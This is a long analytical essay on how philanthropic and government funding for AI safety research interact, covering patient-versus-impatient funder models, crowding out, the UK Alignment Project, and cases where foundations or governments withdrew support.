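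But a donor who cares equally about every year may still want to spend soon. Suppose the donor thinks there is an even chance that money will stop making any difference to AI safety within three years. If the risk is the same every month, it has the same effect as a discount rate of about 23% a year. A ministry that thinks money will keep making a difference for decades might discount at only 5%, even after adding some political impatience.

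The philanthropist is then the impatient funder and the government the patient one. If each has $10 billion, and the philanthropist discounts at 25% and the government at 5%, the philanthropist pays for the first 4.7 years and the government pays for the rest. The model supports spending private money first and public money later, which is the reverse of the usual advice for patient foundations.

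The roles change only if the two funders disagree about the risk. Suppose both original funders see an extra 20% yearly risk that money will stop mattering, which raises their discount rates from 10% and 2% to 30% and 22%. The impatient funder still goes first, but the switch comes after 5.5 years instead of 23. It also gains much less from moving first, which brings the switch forward by about nine months instead of more than seven years. So when both funders believe time is short, the patient one has much less reason to wait, and the impatient one has much less power to exploit the other's patience.

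A donor who expects advanced AI soon can also have good reasons to wait. MacAskill and Davidson think money will do the most good during the intelligence explosion, so they would save for it even with a high discount rate. Trammell's basic model can't represent this reason because it assumes that a given amount of spending does the same good in 2027 as in 2030. An earlier Trammell paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), lets the cost of the public good and the interest rate change over time, which would suit a donor who expects AI labour to become cheap.

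A donor who waits may also need to reassure the impatient funder that somebody will still be there to take over. Forethought suggests the donor could do this by giving irrevocable control of the money to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can do.

### When the years run out

Trammell's funders plan for an endless future, but AI safety may have a decisive period after which more money can't change the result. A known deadline makes patience much less important. Suppose both funders know that money will stop mattering in exactly five years and fix their plans at the start. If the impatient funder has $4 billion and a discount rate of 10%, and the patient funder has $1 billion and a rate of 2%, the impatient funder pays for about the first 3.8 years and the patient funder pays for the rest. The impatient funder has 80% of the money and covers about 76% of the time, so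 the division mostly follows their budgets.

But no one knows when the decisive period will end. If it ended after three years instead of five, the patient funder would still have its whole $1 billion unspent. A foundation that plans to fund the final years should therefore spend some money earlier than the five-year plan suggests, or at least be ready to start on short notice.

### Work that has to come first

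In the basic model, spending does all its good immediately. Much AI safety work takes longer to help. For example, a researcher trained this year may be most useful in 2035. A patient funder cares more about 2035 than an impatient one does, but it may still prefer to invest the money now and pay for more such work later. Trammell compares building one school today with building two in 20 years. Both choices benefit children for decades, and a more patient funder is more willing to wait so that it can build two.

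Trammell proves that the funders still take turns under a condition called single crossing. The condition compares, for example, the year-by-year benefits of a sum spent this year with those of the same sum invested and spent in three years. It allows this year's spending to produce more benefit at first and less later, or one choice to produce more throughout. The condition fails if this year's spending starts out producing less benefit and later produces more.

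Training can reverse the order in which the impatient funder spends first and the patient one spends later. Suppose $10 million spent in 2027 trains researchers who do useful work from 2032 to 2060, but a funder who waits until 2029 can only buy emergency tests that are useful until 2031. The earlier spending then has the later benefits, so a patient funder would rather pay for the training in 2027, and an impatient one would rather wait for the tests. This gives the patient funder a reason to build durable infrastructure before the impatient funder spends.

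The example works only because nothing the money could fund in 2029 would have benefits that last as long. If it could train researchers just as well then, a patient funder might still prefer to wait and train more of them. So the case for patient funders spending first depends on opportunities that will disappear, such as a chance to train mentors before a surge makes everyone need them at once.

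Bogatov (2018), in *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game*, models this kind of preparation. In each period, players can spend money on making contributions more productive, and the improvement carries over to later periods. They then decide how much of the rest to contribute. The group does best by spending everything on productivity at first and later switching to contributing everything.

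The players won't necessarily follow that plan. Bogatov finds infinitely many equilibria, in which they may invest any amount. In AI safety, everyone might benefit if somebody built good laboratories before the large grants began, but each funder might leave it to someone else. The model shows what should come first, but not whether a foundation or a government should pay for it.

### Funders with different aims and changing budgets

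In Trammell's model, the funders value exactly the same work, but governments and philanthropies often don't. Suppose a government pays only for tests of whether AI models can help hackers, while a foundation cares most about whether models deceive their users. The foundation is the only funder of research on deception. If it discounts at 2%, it should spend 2% of its money on that research every year, starting now. Waiting benefits the foundation only for work that it values and the government already funds.

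Most real cases lie in between. A government laboratory built to test for hacking might later test for deception with the same staff and computers, so a foundation could reasonably let the government pay for the laboratory and save its own money for the research. Trammell suggests that when there are several kinds of public good, funders may divide them by subject as well as by time. Before deciding to wait, a foundation should therefore ask which parts of AI safety a government is paying for.

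Governments also raise money each year rather than drawing on a fixed fortune that runs out. An agency with $50 million a year can't spend its 2035 budget in 2027, so it can't spend everything early and leave the later years to a foundation. Trammell treats this as a cap on how fast the impatient funder can spend. If the cap is tight enough, the advantage of moving first disappears. A national government could exceed the cap by borrowing, but it could also raise new taxes in year 24, so a foundation waiting for the government's money to run out might never start spending.

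A foundation can just as easily make the opposite mistake of expecting a ministry to pay for the early years, then finding in year five that the ministry never started. This can't happen in the model, where both budgets are known and each funder is certain to spend all of its own. In practice, a foundation can check whether the legislature has approved the money and whether the ministry has hired anyone with it.

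Trammell fixes each funder's budget to isolate the effect of patience. This also leaves out the effect one funder has on the size of the other's budget. A legislature, for example, can decide how much to spend after it sees what philanthropists are doing. It might vote less money for AI safety because a foundation has announced a $10 billion reserve, or more because the foundation has already built a laboratory worth expanding.

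## How public and private money displace or attract each other

Economists have studied how public and private funders react to each other mainly by measuring how donations change when a charity or university wins government money. Their estimates range from a loss of more than a dollar in donations to a gain of 65 cents for each public dollar.

### How a grant can displace its full value

Suppose two donors each have $90 million to divide between AI safety and a cause of their own, such as a local hospital. Each cares equally about AI safety's total funding, whoever provides it, and the money left for their own cause. As in the earlier examples, every doubling of either sum does the same amount of good.

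With these preferences, a donor stops giving when AI safety's total funding equals what the donor has left. This happens when each donor gives $30 million. AI safety then has $60 million, and each donor has $60 million left for the hospital.

Now the government taxes each donor $10 million and gives the $20 million to AI safety. If each donor still gave $30 million, AI safety would have $80 million and each donor would have only $50 million left for the hospital. So each donor cuts their gift to $20 million. AI safety is back at $60 million, and each donor again has $60 million for the hospital. The $20 million grant has displaced $20 million in donations.

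The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose a donor with wealth *w* gives *g*, and AI safety gets *H* from everyone else. The donor's benefit is:

*U*(*w* − *g*, *g* + *H*)

The first term is the money the donor has left and the second is AI safety's total. If the government takes a tax *t* from the donor and gives it to AI safety, the benefit becomes:

*U*(*w* − *t* − *g*, *g* + *t* + *H*)

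This is the same formula with *g* + *t* in place of *g*. The donor now wants the gift and the tax together to equal the gift that was best before, so the gift falls by *t*. If every donor does this, *H* stays the same too. The argument fails only if the tax is larger than the original gift, because a donor can't give a negative amount.

The economist Peter Warr set out this theory in 1982. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian developed it in 1986 and showed that a grant does raise the total if some of the tax comes from people who weren't giving. This exception covers most public spending on AI safety, since the field's donors pay a tiny share of national taxes. The table repeats the example with other taxpayers providing all the public money.

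| Public money | The two donors' gifts | AI safety's total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| $20 million | $47 million | $67 million |
| $60 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| $90 million | $0 | $90 million |
| $300 million | $0 | $300 million |

The first $90 million of public money displaces $60 million in donations. The donors then have nothing left to withdraw, so each further public dollar adds a full dollar to total funding. Crowding out is therefore a more serious problem for a small public programme than for a surge in spending. Crowding out also increases with the number of donors. In this example, a single donor would withdraw 50 cents for each public dollar, and ten equal donors would together withdraw 91 cents.

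Donors who withdraw money from one cause can give it to another, such as a hospital. If the other cause is a different kind of AI safety work, the field keeps the money. For example, when a ministry takes over hacking tests, a foundation with a fixed AI safety budget might move its money from those tests to interpretability.

### Why donors might keep giving

The theory assumes that donors care only about the total. James Andreoni argued around 1990 that people also get a "warm glow" from giving, which paying tax doesn't provide. If the two donors in the example also put half as much weight on their own gifts as on the total, a $10 million tax would make each cut their gift by about $7 million instead of $10 million. A foundation's board may feel no glow, but it might still value the credit for starting an institute or a say in what the institute studies.

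The theory also assumes that donors already know how good the work is. Charities have an incentive to exaggerate their quality, so donors look for independent evidence. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) explains that winning a government grant can provide that evidence. An Anthropic employee with $2 million to give and no way to judge alignment research might reasonably support a team that has just passed a government review.

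A third assumption is that every dollar is useful on its own. Suppose a secure testing laboratory costs $50 million to open, half a laboratory is useless, and no donor can afford more than $20 million. If each donor expects the others to give nothing, nobody gives. Fundraisers often deal with this by raising about 30% of the money from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. A government can do the same with a seed grant. If it gives $30 million, a single donor can cover the rest. If it gives the full $50 million, donors have nothing left to pay for. A seed grant can therefore attract private money or displace it, depending on its size.

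Finally, the theory leaves out fundraising, which charities have to spend money on. Many charities set a target for the year and more or less stop fundraising when they reach it, because their managers can't keep any surplus and the groups that rate charities mark them down for high fundraising costs. A grant can therefore reduce donations even if no donor has heard of it, because the charity does less fundraising.

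### What happens when a charity wins a grant

Crowding out is hard to measure because the same events often affect both public and private giving. After a hurricane, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross. A simple comparison would suggest that the government's money attracted the donations, even though the hurricane caused both. An AI disaster would have the same effect on safety funding.

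Abigail Payne tried to remove this bias in a 1998 study of American charities. She needed a factor that changed a charity's government grants without giving donors any other reason to change their gifts, so she used total government payments to individuals in the charity's state. With this correction, donations fell by about 50 cents for each dollar of government money, whereas a simple comparison had shown no crowding out.

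Andreoni and Payne (2010), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, then studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly providers of social services, between 1985 and 2002. To predict grants, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress. They found that a $1,000 grant reduced donations by $727, in two steps:

- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising. Each of those dollars would have brought in more than $5, so the charity lost $772 of donations.
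- Donors themselves gave $45 more, perhaps because the grant made the charity look better.

After counting the $137 it saved, the charity had $410 more to spend than before the grant. The estimate depends on which charities are in the sample, falling to 55% without crime and legal charities and rising to 126% with environmental ones. The exact figure is also less reliable because congressional seniority was a fairly weak predictor of grants. But fundraising accounted for most of the loss in nearly every version.

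The results in Canada were similar. Andreoni reports on a study of more than 13,000 charities over 15 years in which crowding out was close to 100%, with 64% of it coming from reduced fundraising. People who gave directly gave more after a charity received a grant, while the losses came from fundraising events such as gala dinners.

Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith had a better comparison in Britain, where a citizens' panel scores charities that apply for National Lottery money. They looked at more than 5,000 applications for grants of over £60,000 between 2002 and 2005. They could compare winners with losers that had similar scores, which shows roughly what would have happened to the winners without a grant. Winning raised a charity's total income, and the results suggested that grants attracted other money (crowding in). The effect was strongest for charities with incomes under £1 million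 and lasted well beyond the year of the award.

This is probably the most useful of the charity studies for AI safety, because the grants mostly paid for new, well-defined projects at organisations that had asked for them. However, the winning charities might have been better than the losing ones in ways the score didn't reflect. The study also measures the effect on the winning charity rather than on the cause as a whole. If a donor moved £50,000 from a losing charity to a winning one, the study would count that as crowding in, even though the donor gave no more in total.

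Literature reviews find that government funding has an average effect near zero on private donations. Lu (2016), in *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 to 0.06. De Wit and Bekkers, in *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), found that the result depended heavily on the method. An extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average in experiments, but was associated with an increase of 6 cents in other data.

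The experiments explain part of this gap. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes one in which students shared money with a stranger. In one version, the student started with $18 and the stranger with $2. In the other, the experimenter had already moved $3 from the student to the stranger, so they started with $15 and $5. A student who cared only about the final split would give exactly $3 less in the second version. Students did give less, but the drop was smaller than $3. They also knew exactly how much the stranger already had, whereas few people who give to a food bank know the size of its government grant.

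Averages also hide shifts in giving between causes. In *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues compared public spending and individual giving in 19 countries. They found no clear link between how much governments spent and how much people gave. But where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to other causes, such as the environment and culture. They suggest this is because donors have a roughly fixed sum to give and move it to causes the state isn't already funding.

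### Public money and private money in research

Payne found the opposite of her charity result at American research universities, where an extra dollar of federal research funding brought in about 65 cents of private donations on average (Rotolo, Hopkins and Grassano, 2022, *Do funding sources complement or substitute?*). Federal agencies choose projects through expert review, so a grant is a credible sign of quality, and it can pay for staff and equipment that make the next donation more useful. Donors may still have given some of that money for work quite unlike the research that attracted them.

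A larger study also found that federal funding attracts other money, but it implies much smaller sums. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) followed 3,460 science departments at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. When a department's federal funding rose by 1%, its funding from nonprofits rose by 0.411%, from industry by 0.468% and from state and local government by 0.217%.

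These percentages look large because they apply to small amounts. Federal money made up 63% of university research funding, while nonprofits provided 5% or 6%. For a department with $100 million in research funding, 1% more federal money is $630,000, and 0.411% more nonprofit money is about $23,000. An extra federal dollar is associated with about 4 cents more from nonprofits, or roughly 10 cents more from all three sources together.

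Even that may not be an effect of the federal money. Lanahan and colleagues say they don't claim to show causation, and their model failed one of the standard checks on its method. A department that hires a brilliant professor, for example, may attract both federal and other funders because of the hire.

Their results for computer science, the field closest to AI safety, are mixed. They found no reliable effect across all mathematics and computer science departments, but in those with the largest research budgets, 1% more federal money was associated with 1.06% more from nonprofits and 1.21% more from industry. Extra public money for AI safety might therefore attract donors to Stanford or Berkeley without helping a new group at a small university.

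Results also differ between individual scientists and whole universities. Rotolo and colleagues cite a German study of professors in which government and foundation grants tended to replace each other. A professor can supervise only so many projects, so one large grant may leave little time for a second. AI safety has a severe shortage of senior researchers, so its funding may follow the pattern found among German professors more closely than the one at the universities Payne studied.

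### How AI safety funders differ from ordinary donors

In the American and Canadian studies, crowding out happened mainly because charities stopped asking for donations. This matters less when the donor is Coefficient Giving, which employs people to look for projects and can approach an institute that hasn't applied. But its staff will also ask to see the institute's budget, and if a ministry has just provided $10 million, they may decide that the next $10 million would do more good elsewhere.

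Large AI safety funders therefore know about as much as the students in the experiment, and they are more likely than ordinary donors to withdraw money directly. They also have less need for a government's judgement about quality, since they make their own. But many of the new donors who hold Anthropic shares have money and no staff, so a public grant could influence them a great deal.

When a large funder withdraws from a project, most of the money will probably stay in AI safety. Coefficient Giving has committed itself to the field and would look for another project there. But an employee choosing whether to donate to an alignment institute or to buy malaria nets might move their money out of the field altogether. A study of only one institute's accounts couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

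None of these studies measures how much a public programme raises the price of researchers. Suppose a foundation pays for all the senior researchers in a specialism and the government then begins spending the same amount on their wages. With the short-run elasticity of 0.25 from the earlier example, doubling the wage budget brings in only 15% more researchers. If each funder then employs half of the total, the foundation keeps about 57% of its original staff. If the elasticity rises to 4 once people have had time to train, it keeps 87%. The foundation's accounts would show no crowding out in either case, because its spending has not changed.

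### When private money displaces public money

There is much less evidence on how governments respond to donors. In Lanahan and colleagues' data, a 1% rise in nonprofit funding was associated with almost no rise in state and local funding (0.036%). The study didn't estimate the response of federal agencies, which provide most of the money.

How a government is likely to respond to private money depends on what it wants. Suppose a ministry has decided the country needs 100 tests of AI models each year. If foundations pay for 40, the ministry can meet its target by paying for only 60, so private money displaces public money in full. But if a ministry has no target because it has never considered testing models, a foundation that pays for the first ten tests might show it that the work is possible and worth funding.

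Private money may have attracted public money to research on AI safeguards. Coefficient Giving funded Redwood Research's early work on the subject, and it says that the UK AI Security Institute now does this work too. This would count as crowding in if the institute took up the subject because of the grants. But the institute hires from the same small community and might have taken it up without them.

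Private money can also give a government an excuse to spend less. A finance ministry looking for cuts may ask why taxpayers should fund alignment research when the founders of one AI company have pledged $112 billion. But De Wit and colleagues conclude that private giving is unlikely to make up for public spending cuts.

Foundations are less likely to displace public money if they fund work that a ministry wouldn't, such as research that criticises the ministry. They can also make grants that end on a known date, so that officials have to decide whether to take over the funding. But a good team may break up if the officials say no.

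### When each side waits for the other

A funder can displace another's money before spending anything, because people expect it to spend. Suppose a laboratory would cost $20 million and be worth $6 million a year each to a foundation and a ministry, either of which could pay for it alone. If the foundation waits a year, it loses $6 million of benefit but saves $20 million if the ministry pays in the meantime. Ignoring interest, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the ministry pays that year is more than 30%.

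The ministry can do the same calculation. If each funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will pay, both wait, and a laboratory that either would have willingly paid for doesn't get built. Both may then lower their estimates of that chance, but only after losing a year.

A large private reserve for AI safety could lead a legislature to delay its own spending if the reserve's owner advertises it. An American study described by IZA World of Labor gives this idea some support, although the sums and motives in AI safety are very different. When states used lottery revenue to fund education, private donations to education fell by 8%, partly because some states heavily advertised where the lottery money was going.

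Keeping a reserve secret would avoid this, but founders couldn't plan around the money and governments might duplicate it. It would be better for the owner to say what the reserve will not pay for. If a foundation announces that it will never fund routine testing of commercial models, a ministry has nothing to gain by waiting for it to do so.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest case of public and private funders paying for AI safety together. The UK AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million for research grants, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included Canadian and British public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which also offered up to £5 million of computing credits.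 The project was open to other governments, companies and philanthropists.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and made 60 grants, about one for every 13 applications, averaging about £450,000 each. Recipients included economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, so the Project drew in people from outside the usual AI safety groups.

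The public share of the £27 million is unclear. The new backers in February included OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funds. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives an amount only for OpenAI, which provided £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. Canada promised up to C$1 million, a little over £500,000. That leaves about £21 million split among more than a dozen public and private backers. The public share is at most 79% and could be far lower.

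The growth from £15 million to £27 million shows crowding in only if the new money paid for alignment research that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant did not influence the selection process and allowed the Project to fund more of the proposals that experts had already approved. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects.

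That claim could be true of the Project and still leave the total effect uncertain. The British government might have paid for those 12 projects if OpenAI hadn't, and OpenAI might have given the money to other alignment researchers or spent it on its own. Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- The institute's own budget for the Project before and after each partner joined. If it had planned to spend £12 million and cut this to £8 million when OpenAI arrived, £4 million of OpenAI's money replaced public money.
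- The reviewers' ranking of the 101 shortlisted proposals, with the point at which funding would have stopped without the partners.
- Each partner's other spending on outside alignment research in the years before and after.
- What happened to the 41 shortlisted proposals that lost. If most of them found money elsewhere within a year, the winners could probably have done so too.

Much like the British lottery study, the last comparison would set proposals just above the funding cutoff against those just below it. With so few proposals, it could detect only a large effect. The rejected applicants might also have benefited from the Project, since reaching the shortlist could have impressed other funders.

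Canada's contribution raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Krista Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, says the money was specifically for Canadian research. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that it went to four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. These projects joined a Canadian safety research programme that now has 16 projects. That programme might have funded the same four researchers without the British initiative, though perhaps it wouldn't have found them without the Project's call for proposals.

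The grants also show how public and private money can support projects of different lengths. The Alignment Project's *Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the AI Security Institute funded directly, compared with 6 to 24 months for the Project in general. The institute had expected to choose the winners in November 2025, so a four-month project could finish around the end of the British financial year in March. Annual budgeting probably explains the shorter recommendation. Partners with more flexible money could support the longer projects.

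Other rules made the grants a poor way to build durable infrastructure. The grants didn't cover staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project ended. The Project also normally paid each month in arrears, which may be unmanageable for a new institute that lacks a university's savings. A foundation could lend such an institute three months of salaries so that it could use a much larger public grant.

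Company money is a further complication because the AI Security Institute tests models from some of the companies that pay into its fund. OpenAI's promise not to influence which projects are chosen addresses the most direct danger. But if a quarter of a future fund came from one company, officials might hesitate to publish very damaging test results for that company's newest model. Money from foundations with no stake in the companies would reduce this pressure.

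In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August The Alignment Project had said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Those grants may be just as useful, but the first round's rules had allowed unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals and reapply in future rounds, and anyone who spent the spring doing so had to look elsewhere for funding.

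The change of plan also matters to other funders. A foundation that turned down an alignment researcher in March because the second round was coming would have left them without money from either source. It could have avoided this by offering an immediate grant that the researcher would return if public money arrived. A published plan is weaker evidence of future funding than an appropriation, and a plan for a second round that depends on new contributions from more than a dozen backers is weaker still.

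### Joint programmes and matching offers

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computer science, formed a simpler partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. They set up a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, whose first awards totalled $10.9 million. University researchers applied to the agency in the usual way, and its review panels chose the winners.

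The foundation gained access to researchers who might never have applied to an AI safety charity. A grant from the agency also helps an academic's career, which could matter more to a young professor than the money. In return, the foundation gave up much of its control over which projects to fund. Panels of computer scientists may well favor research on reliable robots over research on models that deceive their developers, which was a less familiar subject in 2023 than it is now.

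The agency's share probably added to total funding for AI safety but not for science as a whole. Without a special appropriation from Congress, the money would have come from other computing research. A donor who cares mainly about AI safety would still count that as a success. The Alignment Project was more complicated because its partners joined at different times and some could add their own conditions or scoring. This made it easier to bring in companies and other governments, but harder to see who had paid for what.

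Matching offers are meant to make one funder's money depend on the other's. In the example with two donors, a fixed public grant of $60 million raised AI safety's total from $60 million to only $80 million, because the donors withdrew $40 million. If the government instead matches their donations dollar for dollar, each dollar a donor withdraws reduces the total by two dollars, and each donor keeps giving $30 million. The government again spends $60 million, but the total is $120 million.

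The advantage of matching is smaller if donors have a fixed target. A foundation that wants a laboratory to have exactly $20 million will give only $10 million if the government matches it. According to IZA World of Labor, a match may also work less well on donors who enjoy giving, because it raises the total without making their own gifts larger.

A matching grant with a deadline can also stop two funders from waiting for each other. A ministry could offer $10 million towards the $20 million laboratory if private donors provide the other half by June. The foundation then has little reason to wait for the ministry to pay for all of it. But this works only if donors believe the ministry would withdraw its offer after the deadline. If they know that the minister has already promised the laboratory to voters, they can ignore the deadline.

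Private money can act as a match without anyone offering one. Coefficient Giving says that many of the groups it supports want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit is 40%, each outside dollar lets it accept 67 cents. Coefficient Giving has also sometimes offered to match other donors dollar for dollar.

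The effect of such a match depends on where the matching dollar would otherwise have gone. If Good Ventures would have given it to another AI safety group, the donor has only moved it. If it would have stayed unspent because Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers, the donor has brought some spending forward. Either way, the field gains less than the two dollars the match appears to add. The same is true of a public match if the ministry would have spent its half on AI safety anyway.

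Governments could also require charities that receive public grants to raise some private money. Andreoni and Payne suggest this because most of the crowding out in their study came from reduced fundraising. By their estimates, a charity that kept up its fundraising would have lost no donations. The requirement makes sense for a food bank that would otherwise cancel its annual appeal, but less sense for an alignment institute that already has enough public money to pay everyone it can hire, because a foundation would have to fund it with money that could have gone to a group with room to grow.

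## The argument for public money now and private money held back

Foundations can keep money for years and most public agencies can't, so one tempting plan is for governments to pay for AI safety now while philanthropists wait. The argument for this plan has four premises:

1. Durable infrastructure needs large sums for many years, which governments can supply and foundations often stop supplying.
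2. If a government doesn't spend money on AI safety this year, it doesn't keep that money for AI safety later.
3. A private reserve holds its value, and its owner stays free to choose how to spend it.
4. A crisis will create needs that only quick, independent money can meet.

Each premise is partly true. Together they make a good case for holding back some private money, but a poor one for holding back nearly all of it.

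### Foundations that stopped paying

The MacArthur Foundation spent four decades funding work to reduce nuclear risk, making nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Toma (2022) calculates in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that by the late 2010s the foundation was providing about $15 million of the $47 million that private funders gave the field each year.

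In 2015 MacArthur set itself the goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Its board later accepted that grantees had achieved a good deal but saw no way to reach that goal, so MacArthur decided to leave, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Grantees learned in February 2021 that the programme would end. The head of one arms control group doubted that anyone he knew in the field had expected it (Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*).

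The foundation eased its exit with three years' notice and about $30 million in final grants, including $12.8 million of flexible support for ten organisations at the centre of the field. Even so, only about half of the ten had replaced any of the money when the programme closed, and most were worried about the future, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). A few grantees elsewhere in the programme noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave.

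Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, because another funder, Longview Philanthropy, was about to start giving around $10 million. She still predicted a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that Longview and its partners awarded that sum to 12 nuclear projects in January 2026, from nearly 500 applications. The field could clearly have used more money, even if many of the rejected proposals were weak.

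This history is weaker evidence for relying on governments than it seems. Forty years is longer than many public programmes last. Governments were also unlikely to take over MacArthur's grants, because many of its grantees wanted to change what governments did with their weapons. The United States was spending about $63 billion a year on nuclear forces, and Toma argues that such a field needs a check on governments. Some AI safety work is also meant to check governments, and it needs steady private money now as well as a reserve for later.

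The FTX Future Fund gave its grantees no notice. It had committed about $160 million when Sam Bankman-Fried's company failed in November 2022, according to a summary of *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* counts $132 million across 262 grants, only part of it for AI safety. One doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave his course because his grant never came. Grantees who had received their money feared having to return it, since American bankruptcy law can let a failed company reclaim payments it made in its last 90 days (The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*).

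Another foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding. It gave $753,162 to help individuals move to other work and made separate grants to organisations. Without a funder that had cash and already knew the field, more of these people would probably have left it.

### Governments that stopped paying

Governments can abandon research too. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began cancelling grants it had already awarded, and by early May it had ended nearly 1,400, worth about $1 billion (The Hechinger Report (2025)). One was a $1.5 million study of bird feeding at Virginia Tech. The team had spent years and more than $1 million designing the study and collecting the data, and then lost the funding to analyse them (Doyle (2025), *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants*).

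The National Institutes of Health (NIH) disrupted far more money, terminating or freezing grants with $7.53 billion left to spend, according to Scott and Ross's *NIH data updates* (2026). But by June 2026, only $530 million of that, or about 7%, was still unavailable to researchers. NSF grantees fared worse, with $693 million still missing in March 2026, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026).

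Congress protected the overall budgets better than the agencies protected individual grants. The president asked it to cut the NSF by 57%, but lawmakers settled on $8.8 billion, about 3% less than the year before (FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). This is evidence that public funding is durable, though it doesn't help a laboratory that has already laid off its staff.

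Restored money can also be hard to plan around. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025), a researcher who got her grant back said she didn't fully trust the government not to end it again. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none, and the agency had already terminated two of those grants once, according to Grant Witness (2026).

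A government can also weaken an institution without cutting its budget. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

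By November the centre had a new name and no permanent head, and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* report. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry.

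The British AI Security Institute has six to eight times as much money, but the US government can limit what it does. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share some new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute still had some access, having tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

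Governments can supply larger sums than foundations, but not always more dependable ones. Public money is safest when spent on things that remain useful after a grant ends, such as trained people, published methods and equipment that a university owns. It also helps if several countries pay for separate institutes, because the governments are unlikely to all lose interest at the same time.

### What happens if governments don't spend now

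Most agencies lose money they don't spend, and money that a legislature never approves isn't saved for later. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the American testing centre a permanent basis in law, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year. At that level it would have received about $300 million over the last three fiscal years instead of $30 million, and Congress didn't set aside the difference for AI safety.

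The lost time matters more than the missing money. A rich government could still borrow $270 million in 2030, but the centre could not get back three years in which it could have trained testers and built trust with AI companies.

Governments may also find safety research easier to support than other AI policy. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) argues that politicians have little to gain from restricting AI while AI gets little public attention. Research into controlling AI is relatively cheap, and both parties can support it as protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

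Fox suggests that 11 countries each add 1% of their public research spending to a shared fund. He estimates that this would have raised global alignment spending almost tenfold, from at most $400 million a year. The increase would look smaller now, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its wider AI safety programme in August 2026 alone.

But philanthropists can't make governments spend. Obernolte's bill offers the centre $20 million a year. He proposed $100 million in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The president's science adviser told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources, yet in November it still had $10 million a year. A foundation that stopped funding model testing because the government ought to pay for it would leave much of the work undone.

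Foundations should therefore hold money back only where public money has already arrived. In Britain, for example, a foundation can reasonably leave much of the routine testing to the AI Security Institute. In the United States, it would be leaving that testing to an office that has a small budget and can't publish its results.

### Whether a private reserve stays valuable and free

Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on one company, FTX, and the Future Fund collapsed when FTX did. Anthropic and OpenAI are very different businesses from FTX, but donors who keep all their shares in one of them run a similar risk. Even a growing reserve makes less difference if other donors' fortunes grow as fast.

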